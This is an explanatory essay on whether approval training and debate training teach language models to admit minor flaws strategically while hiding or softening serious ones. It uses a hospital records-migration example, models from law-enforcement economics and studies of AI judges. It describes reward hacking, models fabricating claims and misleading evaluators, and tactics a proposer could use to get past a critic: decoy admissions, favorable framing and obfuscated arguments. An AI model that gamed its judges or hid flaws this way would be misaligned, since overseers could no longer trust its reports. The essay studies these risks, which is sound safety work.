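# Whether Language Models Trained on Approval Learn Strategic Concessions and Favorable Framing

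## How models are trained on approval, and what kinds of admission they can make

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a huge amount of existing writing. A second phase, post-training, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, writes code or drafts plans. Much of post-training is approval training, in which the model produces an answer, a judge rates it, and training makes favorably rated answers more likely. The judge can be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an AI system with grading instructions.

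People who ask for a plan usually also want to know its weaknesses, so a model that drafts one may add a paragraph about them. Under approval training, the judge who rates the plan also reads this paragraph, and it affects the score. A more informative paragraph can lower the score, and it is an open question whether training teaches a model to inform the judge or to raise its score, especially once a rival model attacks the plan.

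### From approval to reward

The best-known form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train the model on example dialogues until it reliably answers questions instead of continuing the text. Then they collect comparisons by having people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. People can't rate every answer the model produces during training, so developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small addition that outputs a single number.

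The standard reward model gives each answer a score r and treats the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two plans have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A plan that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training picks the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the reasons for those choices, so if reviewers tended to pick plans that sounded confident, the reward model would learn to give such plans higher scores.

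The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over thousands of batches or more. Most recipes also penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior, because the score is at best a proxy for what the developers want, and a model optimized hard enough will learn to give answers that score well but aren't what they want.

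Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) help explain that gap in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish what developers want (a correct answer, as patient experts would establish it) from what people approve when they are short of time, and both from the automatic score that stands in for human approval during training. In their study, evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to check a program. People in that position take shortcuts. They miss subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and a reward model trained on their choices picks up the same weaknesses. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model gains reward by exploiting errors in how reward is assigned, without doing the task any better.

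AI judges are increasingly replacing human raters, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more and that of an AI comparison at less than a cent. An AI judge can compare two answers, as a person would, or grade one answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that particular task. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the simplest scoring rule, in which an AI verifier marks each criterion pass or fail and the reward is the share of passes. If one criterion reads "the plan discusses its weaknesses," a verifier that applies it literally will pass a plan that discusses any weakness, however trivial.

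AI judges also have biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true quality of the answer, plus a bias term, plus random noise. The bias term includes preferences for length, flattery and text that vouches for its own correctness. The paper defines reward hacking as training in which the bias term keeps growing. A paragraph admitting a plan's weaknesses can affect the score through either the quality term or the bias term. It may help the judge rate the plan accurately, or it may only make the author seem trustworthy or unsure.

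### Adding a critic

In single-player training, which some papers call consultancy, the model faces the judge alone. Debate training adds an opponent. One model, the proposer, offers an answer or plan and earns reward when the judge approves it, while a rival model, the critic, earns reward when the judge rejects it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this built at Google DeepMind. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A proposer, "Alice," writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic, "Bob," writes a short critique of it. A weaker AI model, which stays fixed throughout training, reads everything and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is 1 − r, so whatever one gains the other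 loses. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

A few details of this setup are relevant to admissions. Both players reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning. Alice's prompt includes a warning that an opponent will search her work for any error or omission. A single model plays both parts under different prompts, so it could in principle use what it learns about finding flaws as Bob when it writes as Alice. In a longer version, Alice also replies to Bob's critique, so she can concede something both before and after it.

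Admissions made before the attack matter more. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they keep only Alice's first response. They compare Bob to a highly motivated attorney who argues one side as hard as possible whatever the merits, and they accept that Bob may lie. Users therefore get a proposer, Alice, that learned to write for a judge who was about to hear from such an attorney.

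Still, Alice's task didn't include writing a paragraph on weaknesses. Her final answer was right or wrong, and the judge was instructed to decide on that alone. A plan, however, can deserve approval even if it has serious flaws.

### One plan, four paragraphs

Suppose a model has drafted a plan to move a hospital's patient records to a new computer system and knows of three flaws. Flaw A is that records could be lost if the new system fails and the attempt to restore the old one (the rollback) also fails. Flaw B is a likely delay of two weeks. Flaw C is the extra cost of staff training. The model has to write something in the plan's "Weaknesses" section.

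It could say nothing about any of the flaws:

> The plan follows the usual sequence for a move of this kind, and the project team will review progress every week.

This is silence, which contains no false statement. A sentence such as "the plan has no significant weaknesses" would be a lie.

Or it could write:

> The most serious weakness is the rollback. If it fails, the hospital could lose patient records. The move will also probably finish two weeks late, and staff training will cost more than planned.

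This is candid disclosure, an admission that covers the known flaws in proportion to how much they matter and leaves the judge better informed. An admission can be more complete and still be less candid, for example if it buries the rollback among forty trivial defects.

A third possibility:

> The plan has real drawbacks. The move will probably finish two weeks late, and staff training will cost more than planned.

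If training produced this paragraph because it wins more approval than the alternatives, it is a strategic concession, an admission whose content or timing is selected by its effect on approval. Any reviewer of such a project would first ask about delay and training costs, so the proposer gives up little by raising them. A reviewer could easily miss the rollback problem because it is in the technical detail. The paragraph admits two of the three flaws, which sounds fairly open, but its severity-weighted disclosure (the share of the possible harm it covers) is much lower because the missing flaw is the one that could lose patients' records.

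And finally:

> Staff training will cost more than planned, and the move will probably finish two weeks late. As in any migration, a failed rollback could mean lost records.

This version includes every fact from the candid one. But the most serious flaw now comes last, without being identified as the most serious, and the words "as in any migration" present it as a routine risk. This is favorable framing, which means using wording, order or emphasis to raise approval without changing the stated facts. If the paragraph had said that "some records may be affected," it would have gone beyond favorable framing, because it would no longer tell the judge that records could be lost.

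*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two tactics closely related to these moves, paltering and weasel words. Paltering is using literally true statements to mislead, as in the paper's example of mentioning an investment fund's "strong returns" but not its high risks. Weasel words are vague qualifiers used to avoid a firm statement. The strategic concession above is paltering in the form of a confession. It is arguably more effective than an ordinary half-truth, because a reader who has just seen an author volunteer two drawbacks has some reason to think the list is complete.

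The four kinds can overlap. A paragraph can leave out flaw A and soften flaw B. It can also be both a candid disclosure and a strategic concession. If a critic is nearly certain to find the rollback problem, the proposer may score best by raising it first and in full, and training would then select the candid paragraph because of its effect on approval. An admission is a candid disclosure because of what it covers and what it does for the judge, and it is also a strategic concession if training selected it over others for its effect on approval. Close reading can't show why training selected it, so one would have to change the critic's chance of finding the flaw (its detectability) and see whether the admission changes with it.

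### What "strategic" means here

A concession can be strategic under this definition without the model planning to deceive anyone. Suppose that early in training some of the model's drafts mention the rollback and others happen not to. If the judge scores the drafts that mention it a little lower, each update makes such drafts a little rarer, until the rollback almost never appears in the weaknesses section. The model may also have formed a plan to deceive, for example in its private reasoning, and that would be worth knowing, but the pattern in the output would be the same.

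Developers don't need to want this behavior either. Wen and colleagues use the term "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") for misleading behavior that arises from ordinary training not designed to produce it. Liang and colleagues use "effective intent" for the outcomes that a system's behavior in fact prioritizes. Instructions don't always prevent the behavior. Kenton and colleagues told one version of Bob to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode the instruction.

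The pressure in the hospital case arises because one score covers both the proposer's plan and its weaknesses paragraph, so a damaging admission can lead to the plan being rejected. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a different arrangement, in which the model gives its main answer and then a separate report on its own conduct, the "confession," which is rewarded only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that cheated on the task can be rewarded for admitting it and still keep any reward it earned by cheating.

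### Hiding a flaw and not knowing of it

So far the model has known about all three flaws. Drop that assumption and the evidence becomes harder to read, because a plan that never mentions the rollback looks the same whether the model left the problem out or never noticed it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, run into this difficulty with models that attempt arithmetic puzzles and sometimes fail. They treat failure disclosure, the admission that an attempt did not work, as separate from correctness: a model can be wrong and say so, or be equally wrong and say nothing. Disclosure also takes several steps. The model has to check its work, register the failure, begin a report and finish it, and silence can result from a breakdown at any of them. (A program checks the puzzles and no judge reads the admissions, so this is some distance from a proposer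 trying to win approval.)

Researchers can distinguish a model that is hiding something from one that doesn't know it by questioning the model separately. Liang and colleagues ask it a factual question in multiple-choice form and measure the probability it assigns to the statement being true, which they treat as its internal belief. They then compare these beliefs with what the model tells a user. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that the model's claims either closely follow its beliefs or systematically invert them, and the sign of r shows which. An index near 1 means that its claims are almost uncorrelated with its beliefs.

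For the hospital plan, one could ask the model whether a failed rollback might lose records. A confident yes, next to a weaknesses section that omits the rollback, would be good evidence that the model had the information and left it out. However, a model may recognize a flaw when someone points to it without having thought of it while drafting. Barak and colleagues report that models fail to confess honestly more often when the original fault came from genuine confusion than when it was deliberate. The index would help less than asking, because it works on explicit claims, and a strategic concession misleads by omission while making only true claims that the model believes.

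### Three views

One view is that rivalry makes admissions self-serving, because a proposer that must win against a critic learns to concede what the critic would expose anyway and omit the rest. Another is that rivalry forces candor or better proposals, because a critic with a strong incentive to find the rollback problem leaves the proposer little choice but to disclose or fix it. A third view, which draws on the work of Feng and colleagues, is that rewarding success doesn't determine what a model admits, so two models trained the same way may perform the task equally well but differ widely in their admissions.

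## The case that rivalry teaches self-serving admissions

Scientists who submit a paper usually have to list its limitations, and reviewers read that list before they decide whether to accept it. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) notes that some authors list small weaknesses and omit serious ones so that reviewers have less reason to reject the paper. If rivalry makes admissions self-serving, a proposer trained against a critic will also come to admit small weaknesses and omit serious ones.

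The argument that rivalry teaches self-serving admissions is a reconstruction based on incentives. Its central inequality comes from the economics of law enforcement. Applying it to language models is an inference that no debate experiment has yet confirmed, and the numbers for the hospital plan are only illustrative.

### When an admission pays

Suppose that a plan loses s points of approval when the critic exposes a flaw of severity s. If the proposer admits the flaw first, the plan loses only k × s, with k below 1, as it was for the mock jurors that Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle studied in *Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993). Let q be the flaw's detectability, or the critic's chance of exposing it. Silence then costs q × s on average, and admission costs k × s for certain. Admission is cheaper when

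k × s < q × s, which means k < q.

Greater severity raises the penalty for admitting a flaw and the penalty for being caught hiding it in the same proportion, so the proposer does best by admitting whatever the critic would probably find, whether or not it matters much. This assumes that the penalties for separate flaws add up and that only the average score counts, which is roughly what reinforcement learning maximizes. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derive the same condition for people who have done something harmful. Such people report themselves only if the sanction for reporting is no larger than the probability of an examination times the sanction for getting caught.

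For the hospital plan, let k be 0.5 and give the three flaws these values:

| Flaw | Severity (s) | Detectability (q) | Cost of admitting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a failed rollback could lose records | 10 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| B: two-week delay | 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| C: staff training costs | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The proposer loses 7.0 points by admitting every flaw and 5.6 by admitting none. It loses the fewest points by admitting B and C and saying nothing about A, for a total of 1.5 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 4.0. It then discloses two of the three flaws but only 4 of the 14 points of severity, or 29%.

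The judge also learns very little from the concession, because the critic would have exposed nearly all of it anyway. If the proposer says nothing, the critic exposes 5.6 points of severity on average. If the proposer concedes B and C, the judge always hears about those 4 points and hears about A one time in five, for an average of 6.0. The concession still cuts the proposer's expected loss by more than a quarter.

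Still, the proposer discloses more here than it would without a critic. In single-player training, if the judge finds nothing unaided, every q is 0 and the proposer does best by admitting nothing. Rivalry therefore raises severity-weighted disclosure from 0 to 29%, so the complaint can only be that a partial list looks complete, not that rivalry makes proposers more secretive. A judge who understood the rule would be suspicious of whatever the list left out, which is the starting assumption in theories of full disclosure.

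The table simplifies how real critics and judges behave. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI reviewers catch objective defects such as wrong calculations, warns that they detect some types of error much better than others. This supports the argument, because a proposer could learn which types it can safely leave out of its admissions. Severity is harder to determine. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and their main complaint was that the AI misjudged how serious a problem was by the standards of the field. Approval depends on how serious the judge thinks a problem is, and wording can change that judgment.

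Favorable framing fits the same rule because it lowers k. If the phrase "as in any migration" cuts k for flaw A to 0.15, the proposer loses 1.5 points by admitting A, less than the 2.0 it loses by staying silent. It now mentions all three flaws, for a severity-weighted disclosure of 100%, but the judge still underrates flaw A, which could lose patients' records.

### Firms that report their own violations

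The closest real-world test comes from pollution law. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that reduces fines for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. The EPA's fines have two parts, one for the gravity of the violation and one that recovers what the firm gained by it. Under the policy, the EPA can waive the gravity part entirely.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) work out when a firm should take the offer in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. If the total fine is F, the gravity part is xF, and the EPA would catch the violation without a report with probability p, then reporting costs (1 − x)F and silence costs pF on average. The firm therefore reports when p is greater than 1 − x. The size of the fine doesn't affect the decision, just as severity didn't for the proposer, and 1 − x corresponds to k.

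They then compared what firms reported between 1994 and 1999 with what the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17.0% of those the EPA found. The average fine per violation, before any reduction, was $5,674 for self-reported violations and $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. In one prominent case, the telephone company GTE reported hundreds of failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The EPA waived 98% of the fine, so k was about 0.02, and reporting would have lowered GTE's expected fine even if it had put its chance of getting caught at 3%.

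This looks a lot like conceding B and C, but detectability may not be the reason. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that the gravity part is probably a larger share of the fine for paperwork violations, so k would be lower for minor offenses. Admitting to illegal emissions could also expose a firm to private lawsuits, and paperwork violations may be cheaper for a firm to discover. The policy also excluded violations that had caused serious harm, which would skew the reports toward minor ones whatever firms intended.

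*Turning Themselves In*, a study of the same policy, provides better evidence for the role of q. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled them out for scrutiny. Each of these would make a firm expect discovery. But a language model in training has only its scores to go on, with no equivalent of the lawyers who can weigh such risks for a firm.

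### Confessing something small

An admission may earn its author trust as well as limit the damage. *Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda, 2011) presents a theoretical model in which an expert with a hidden bias chooses which arguments to show a decision maker, who can't tell whether the expert has shown them all. The biased expert always includes some arguments against the option they favor, even though no rival is present to raise them. According to the working-paper version, an honest expert reveals everything and would rarely have arguments on one side only, so a purely favorable report would reveal the expert's bias.

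Suppose the proposer in the hospital example also receives a credibility bonus of 0.6 points, awarded once for making any admission. With no critic, it loses 0.5 points by conceding C, the training costs, and gains 0.6. Conceding B alone would lose it 1.5 points, more than the bonus. The proposer therefore admits only C, which accounts for 1 of the 14 points of severity (7%). Severity no longer cancels out, because the bonus is the same size for every flaw. The bonus outweighs the loss from an admission only if the flaw's severity is below 1.2, so it favors the most trivial flaw.

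With a critic present, the bonus reduces the proposer's loss for conceding B and C from 4.0 to 3.4 but doesn't change which flaws the proposer admits. Token confessions are therefore a risk of approval training in general, not a result of rivalry.

The size of the bonus depends on the judge. Dziuda's decision maker knows what a biased expert would do and isn't influenced by the unfavorable arguments such an expert reveals. AI judges may be easier to influence. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty AI models review conference submissions. The Claude models from Opus 5 onward praised honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 50% to 67% of their reviews, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6. But Guo found little sign that this praise raised scores.

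An admission can also draw attention away from another flaw. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI reviewers echo the limitations authors disclose 4.5 times as much as human reviewers do. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an AI reviewer adopted limitations planted in a paper as new criticisms and dropped several of its original ones.

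If admitting B and C lowers the detectability of A from 0.2 to 0.1, the proposer's expected loss falls from 4.0 to 3.0. A decoy admission can benefit the proposer even if no one would have found the flaw it admits. Conceding C loses the proposer 0.5 points, and A has a severity of 10, so the concession makes up for that loss if it lowers A's detectability by five percentage points. If A were more severe, a smaller reduction would be enough.

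Pfaff and Sanchirico consider the same idea for polluters under the name "red herring," although their conversations with EPA staff about it were inconclusive. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that reported themselves. But those firms then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter enforcement seems to have been deserved.

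A critic in debate training should be harder to distract than a regulator or an ordinary AI reviewer. It gets little reward for repeating a flaw the judge has just read about, so training should push it toward what the proposer left out. It might still use its short critique to argue that the delay is worse than the proposer admits. Manipulating reviewers is also unreliable. In 31.6% of the rounds Yang and colleagues ran, the reviewer's criticisms became more severe.

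### What would change the proposer's choice

Suppose a better critic finds the rollback problem 60% of the time. Silence about A now loses the proposer 6.0 points and admission still loses it 5.0, so the proposer admits all three flaws, and severity-weighted disclosure rises from 29% to 100%. But improving the critic from 20% to 45% more than doubles its success rate without changing the weaknesses paragraph. Developers who judged a critic by the proposer's candor would therefore see no progress for a long time and then a great deal at once, though the change would be less abrupt in practice because k and q vary from plan to plan. The proposer also writes the plan, so it could lower q again by describing the rollback more obscurely.

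With a lower k, full disclosure can still lose the proposer the fewest points. If the judge reduces a flaw's severity by only 15% when the proposer admits it, the proposer loses 1.5 points by admitting A and 2.0 by staying silent. Some AI judges may already be more lenient than that. Guo deleted the statements of limitations from 21 papers and had three AI models rate both versions. Stating the limitations lowered a paper's rating by an average of at most 0.1 percentile points with the two GPT models and 0.8 with Claude Opus 5.5.

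If k really is close to zero, a proposer has almost no motive to hide anything. But the authors chose which limitations to state, perhaps because admitting those did little harm, so the result may not apply to a flaw like A. Also, as k approaches zero, a plan with an admitted risk of losing patients' records scores nearly as well as one that protects them, so training favors the safer plan less.

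The judge could instead penalize flaws more heavily when the proposer leaves them out. If the penalty for an unadmitted flaw that is exposed is m × s, the proposer does better by admitting the flaw when k is less than m × q. This requires m to exceed 2.5 for A, and 25 for a flaw that the critic finds only 2% of the time.

Kaplow and Shavell describe an extreme version of this, an optimal scheme in which false reports carry the largest possible sanction. The authority most often examines people who admit nothing, less often those who admit to minor acts, and never those who admit to the worst acts. A decoy would be nearly useless under this scheme, because the proposer could still be searched after a small confession.

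Approval training can't fully copy Kaplow and Shavell's scheme. The reward in Kenton and colleagues' setup can't go below zero, so if flaw A alone is enough to reduce the plan's score to zero, the judge can't lower it further for hiding the flaw. Kaplow and Shavell's offenders also know what they did. A judge who penalizes every omission will penalize the proposer for flaws it never noticed, and training would then favor long lists of every conceivable defect.

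Finally, the proposer may be able to repair the plan. Fixing a flaw is worthwhile when the fix loses less approval than either silence or admission would, that is, less than the smaller of q × s and k × s. This limit again depends on severity, and is 2.0 points for A, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C. Suppose a tested second backup would remove flaw A but lower the plan's approval by 1.8 points, because it makes the project longer and more expensive. The loss is below the 2.0 limit, so the proposer adds the backup. The paragraph that mentions only the delay and the training costs is then a complete account of what is still wrong.

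Without a critic, q would be 0 and the proposer would never gain by including the backup. The pressure from the critic that teaches selective confession can therefore also improve the plan, although not as much as the hospital would want. The repair is worth up to 10 points to the hospital but only up to 2 to the proposer.

### Whether training would find this policy

The proposer doesn't have to calculate any of this, because training favors whichever paragraphs happen to score best.

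Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that training produced a cruder tactic, fabricating claims, in this way. They had small language models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, where the models had to argue from a fixed set of evidence. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the models moved an AI juror toward conviction. After 100 training steps against a juror who began at a 10% chance of convicting, the models fabricated more than six claims per trial, up from about one, without being told to. Both honest and dishonest tactics were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, and the reward didn't distinguish between them, so training could favor whatever was easiest to discover.

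The models also became worse during training at recognizing fabricated claims, which suggests that some of the fabrication wasn't deliberate. This is good evidence that a self-serving tactic can emerge without a plan. It is weaker evidence about concessions, since the prosecutors had no opponent and Wei and colleagues didn't measure admissions.

Some parts of the policy would be easier to learn than others. Suppose each point in the hospital example is worth two percentage points of approval, and the judge votes eight times on each plan and approves about 60% of the time. Leaving out A then gains 6 percentage points over admitting it, while conceding B gains 2.4 over silence and conceding C gains 0.8. If the votes are independent, chance gives a single score a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. For the advantage of omitting A to reach twice its standard error, training needs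 about 70 drafts that mention A and 70 that don't. B needs about 420 of each kind, and C needs about 3,750. Severity cancels out of the rule but still affects how fast the policy is learned, so the most serious admission would probably disappear first.

The concessions could take much longer to learn, because training can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes. Debate prompts may make concessions rare. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions make winning the primary objective and forbid debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. A debater could still admit a minor weakness, but probably wouldn't do so often. If the proposer concedes B in only one draft in a hundred, collecting 420 examples takes 42,000 drafts, and the proposer might settle on silence, with a penalty of 5.6, without ever reaching the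 policy with a penalty of 4.0. Rarity is less of an obstacle when the plan has a "Weaknesses" section, because the model has to write something there.

Judges can be harder to learn from than one would expect from eight independent votes. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and trained only Bob, with a reward for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Bob improved slowly, and they suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to give a clear signal or too resistant to changing its first assessment. A noisy judge would only delay the proposer's learning, but a judge that hardly reacts to what the critic exposes would weaken the argument itself, because the proposer would have little reason to concede anything first.

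## The case that rival critique produces candor or better proposals

The selective confession in the hospital example works because the judge doesn't wonder what is missing. A judge who reads about a late finish and extra training costs, but nothing about a failed rollback, could reasonably ask why. Economists have found that when the judge does ask, nobody gains by hiding anything, under fairly strict conditions. AI safety researchers argue separately that the critic keeps the proposer from gaining by being dishonest. Neither argument assumes that the proposer values honesty.

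### What a skeptical judge infers from silence

Suppose the hospital tests the rollback on a copy of its records. The test is equally likely to recover 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them. The proposer can attach the test report or leave it out, but can't alter it. The judge gives the plan a score equal to the recovery rate the judge expects.

If no proposer ever attached the report, the judge would expect the average result, 70. A proposer with an 80 or 100 would therefore attach it. A judge who realizes this will assume that a missing report means a 40 or a 60, for an average of 50, so a proposer with a 60 will attach the report too. Only proposers with a 40 are left, so the judge will score a missing report as 40, and they gain nothing by withholding it. Economists call this unraveling.

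Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved the general result for a salesman who earns a commission and may conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them. Grossman published essentially the same argument that year. In Milgrom's proof, the salesman can always reveal everything, so the buyer never rates a product below its true worth. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is also right on average, so he could overrate some products only if he underrated others. Since he underrates none, he rates every product correctly.

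The proof assumes a lot about what the buyer can check. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The reported facts must also be checkable, which matters most for the best products. If proposers could write down any recovery rate, all of them would write 100. The judge would then ignore the number and score every plan at 70, and a missing number would no longer look suspicious. An admission needs little checking, because few proposers would invent a serious flaw, but the pressure to admit one comes from proposers with better plans proving that theirs don't have it. A hospital can test a rollback but not whether the project will finish on time, so a proposer that says nothing about delay may have no way to prove that there won't be one.

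### What a critic adds

Unraveling doesn't require a critic. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) show that competition between informed parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. Without that sophistication or knowledge, competition generally isn't enough, though it can reduce or even eliminate the need for sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give a version of this condition in which full revelation follows if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

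Suppose a credulous judge scores every missing report at 70. A proposer alone with this judge will withhold a report with a result of 40 or 60 and get 70 instead. If a critic also has a copy of the report and gains when the score falls, the critic will reveal a result of 40 or 60 and the proposer will reveal a result of 80 or 100, so the judge always sees the report.

However, the judge learns the bad news from the critic, while the proposer still omits it. A hospital that later used the proposer without the critic would get a model that had learned to leave bad news for someone else to report. But if the critic always has the report, any omission is certain to be exposed, so even a slightly smaller penalty for disclosing the bad news first would lead the proposer to do so.

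The critic also needs access to the right facts. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, each of two drug companies decides whether to let patients learn how well its drug would work for them. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the better one has more than a 50% chance of working well. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If both do, each sells to 34%. But if only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, so neither reveals anything, and patients learn less than if the companies had colluded. If each company could also reveal facts about the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

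If two proposers with rival plans could each describe only their own plan, they would be in the same position as the companies. A critic that can examine the proposer's plan is in a better position, provided it sees what the proposer saw. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, Alice's reasoning is private, so Bob would have to discover for himself any problem that she considered but did not mention.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no party can drown out another's information with useless messages. This assumption can fail in debate training. Kenton and colleagues, for example, had to limit the length of critiques because Bob was exploiting the judge's preference for long ones.

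Theorists get different results when the parties speak in turn. Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that each party may then stay quiet for fear of prompting further revelations. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) is more favorable to the debate format. For parties who can lie but face larger penalties for larger lies, it singles out consulting opposed parties publicly and in sequence as efficient and robust to collusion. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which adding parties reduces disclosure and leaves the receiver worse off.

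### Why lying might lose a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making statements to a human judge. The judge might pick the agent that said "the most useful true thing." The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, Irving et al. hope that at every Nash equilibrium, where neither agent could do better by changing only its own strategy, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible and look for details the other missed.

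Lying about a plan is plausibly harder than refuting the lie. A proposer that says a data migration can't lose records has to defend every step, while the critic needs only one step that fails. But a weaknesses section that lists the delay and the training costs contains no lie to refute, even if it omits a serious problem with the rollback. Developers could make the proposer state that the plan has no other serious weaknesses, which the critic could refute by pointing to the rollback problem. Favorable framing is harder to rule out, because an agent that tells the truth as convincingly as possible may still list that problem last and call it routine.

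The penalty for getting caught also matters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that in the original proposal, judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than the truth, this rule implies that optimal debaters never lie. Suppose a plan has 60 points of approval and a false claim of completeness would add 6. If exposure reduces the score to zero, lying raises the expected score only when the critic's chance of exposing the lie is below 6/66, or about 9%. If exposure reduces the score to 50, that threshold rises to 37.5%. The 2023 study relaxed the automatic rule and had judges report probabilities, so that they could express low confidence after an unhelpful debate.

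Some lies may be very hard to expose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which the opponent can only guess at random where the false claim is. If the case for the migration's safety has 50 steps and one is false, a critic with room to challenge only one step will find the false one 2% of the time. The proposer then benefits from lying even under the automatic rule. Stronger critics wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a stronger proposer could write longer and more tangled arguments.

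### Repairing a flaw instead of admitting it

Kenton and colleagues defend debate training on different grounds. They keep only Alice's first response, so they mostly don't care whether Bob, her critic, argues fairly, as long as that response is correct and aligned. Bob can tailor his attack to her response, and they consider this advantage conservative because her response has to be overwhelmingly convincing. Their main aim is to stop reward errors from teaching bad behavior, and they don't see training on honesty datasets as debate's main benefit. This is an argument for better proposals, and any gain in candor would be a by-product.

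Economists have a related argument for one-sided advocates. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize them, considered an employer who can't observe how hard people work to gather information and can base their pay only on the final decision. The employer does better with two opposed advocates than with one neutral investigator. A critic whose reward depends on the verdict is in a similar position to one of those advocates.

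Even a lying critic can improve the proposer's plans if its attacks work better on bad plans than on good ones. Suppose it gets 80% of flawed plans rejected and 30% of sound ones. Fixing a flawed plan then raises its chance of approval by 50 percentage points, even though the critic misleads the judge about many sound plans. If the critic instead gets 80% of all plans rejected, whether or not they are sound, fixing a plan doesn't raise its chance of approval.

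A stronger critic can also lead the proposer to fix a flaw it would otherwise have hidden, without ever admitting it. Suppose the second backup that removes flaw A lowered approval by 3 points instead of 1.8. If the critic found the flaw 20% of the time, the proposer would leave it in and not disclose it. Once the critic finds it more than 30% of the time, the proposer does best by adding the backup. Without that option, the proposer would admit the flaw once the critic's rate passed 50%, but by then the backup has already removed it. A developer who tracked only the weaknesses section would see the same two minor admissions throughout and miss the improvement in the plan.

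But a proposer under attack may also choose a worse plan because it is easier to defend. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) models an agent who picks a project with an uncertain outcome. The agent and a hostile challenger each have some chance of obtaining proof of the outcome, which they can show to an observer or withhold. In the version closest to approval training, the agent cares only about what the observer believes.

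Without a challenger, the agent has reason to choose a risky project over a safe one that is worth more on average. In one example, the safe project is worth 4 for certain, and the risky one is worth 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. If the agent has some chance of obtaining proof of the result, but no more than one half, it chooses the risky project because it can show a 6 and hide a 0.

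When only the challenger can obtain proof, the agent becomes too cautious. Suppose the risky project is instead worth 0 or 10, for an average of 5, and the challenger obtains proof half the time. The challenger would expose a 0 and never mention a 10, so the agent settles for the project worth 4. The hospital could end up with a plan that keeps the old computer system for another decade because a critic would find little in it to attack.

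In the worst cases, caution is also the more damaging mistake. The agent always gets at least half the value of the best available project when only the agent may have proof, but can end up with almost none when only a challenger may have it. The agent chooses efficiently when both are equally likely to have proof. Debate training may come close to this balance if one model plays both parts, though only the proposer has access to the reasoning it produced while writing.

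### Silence that could mean ignorance

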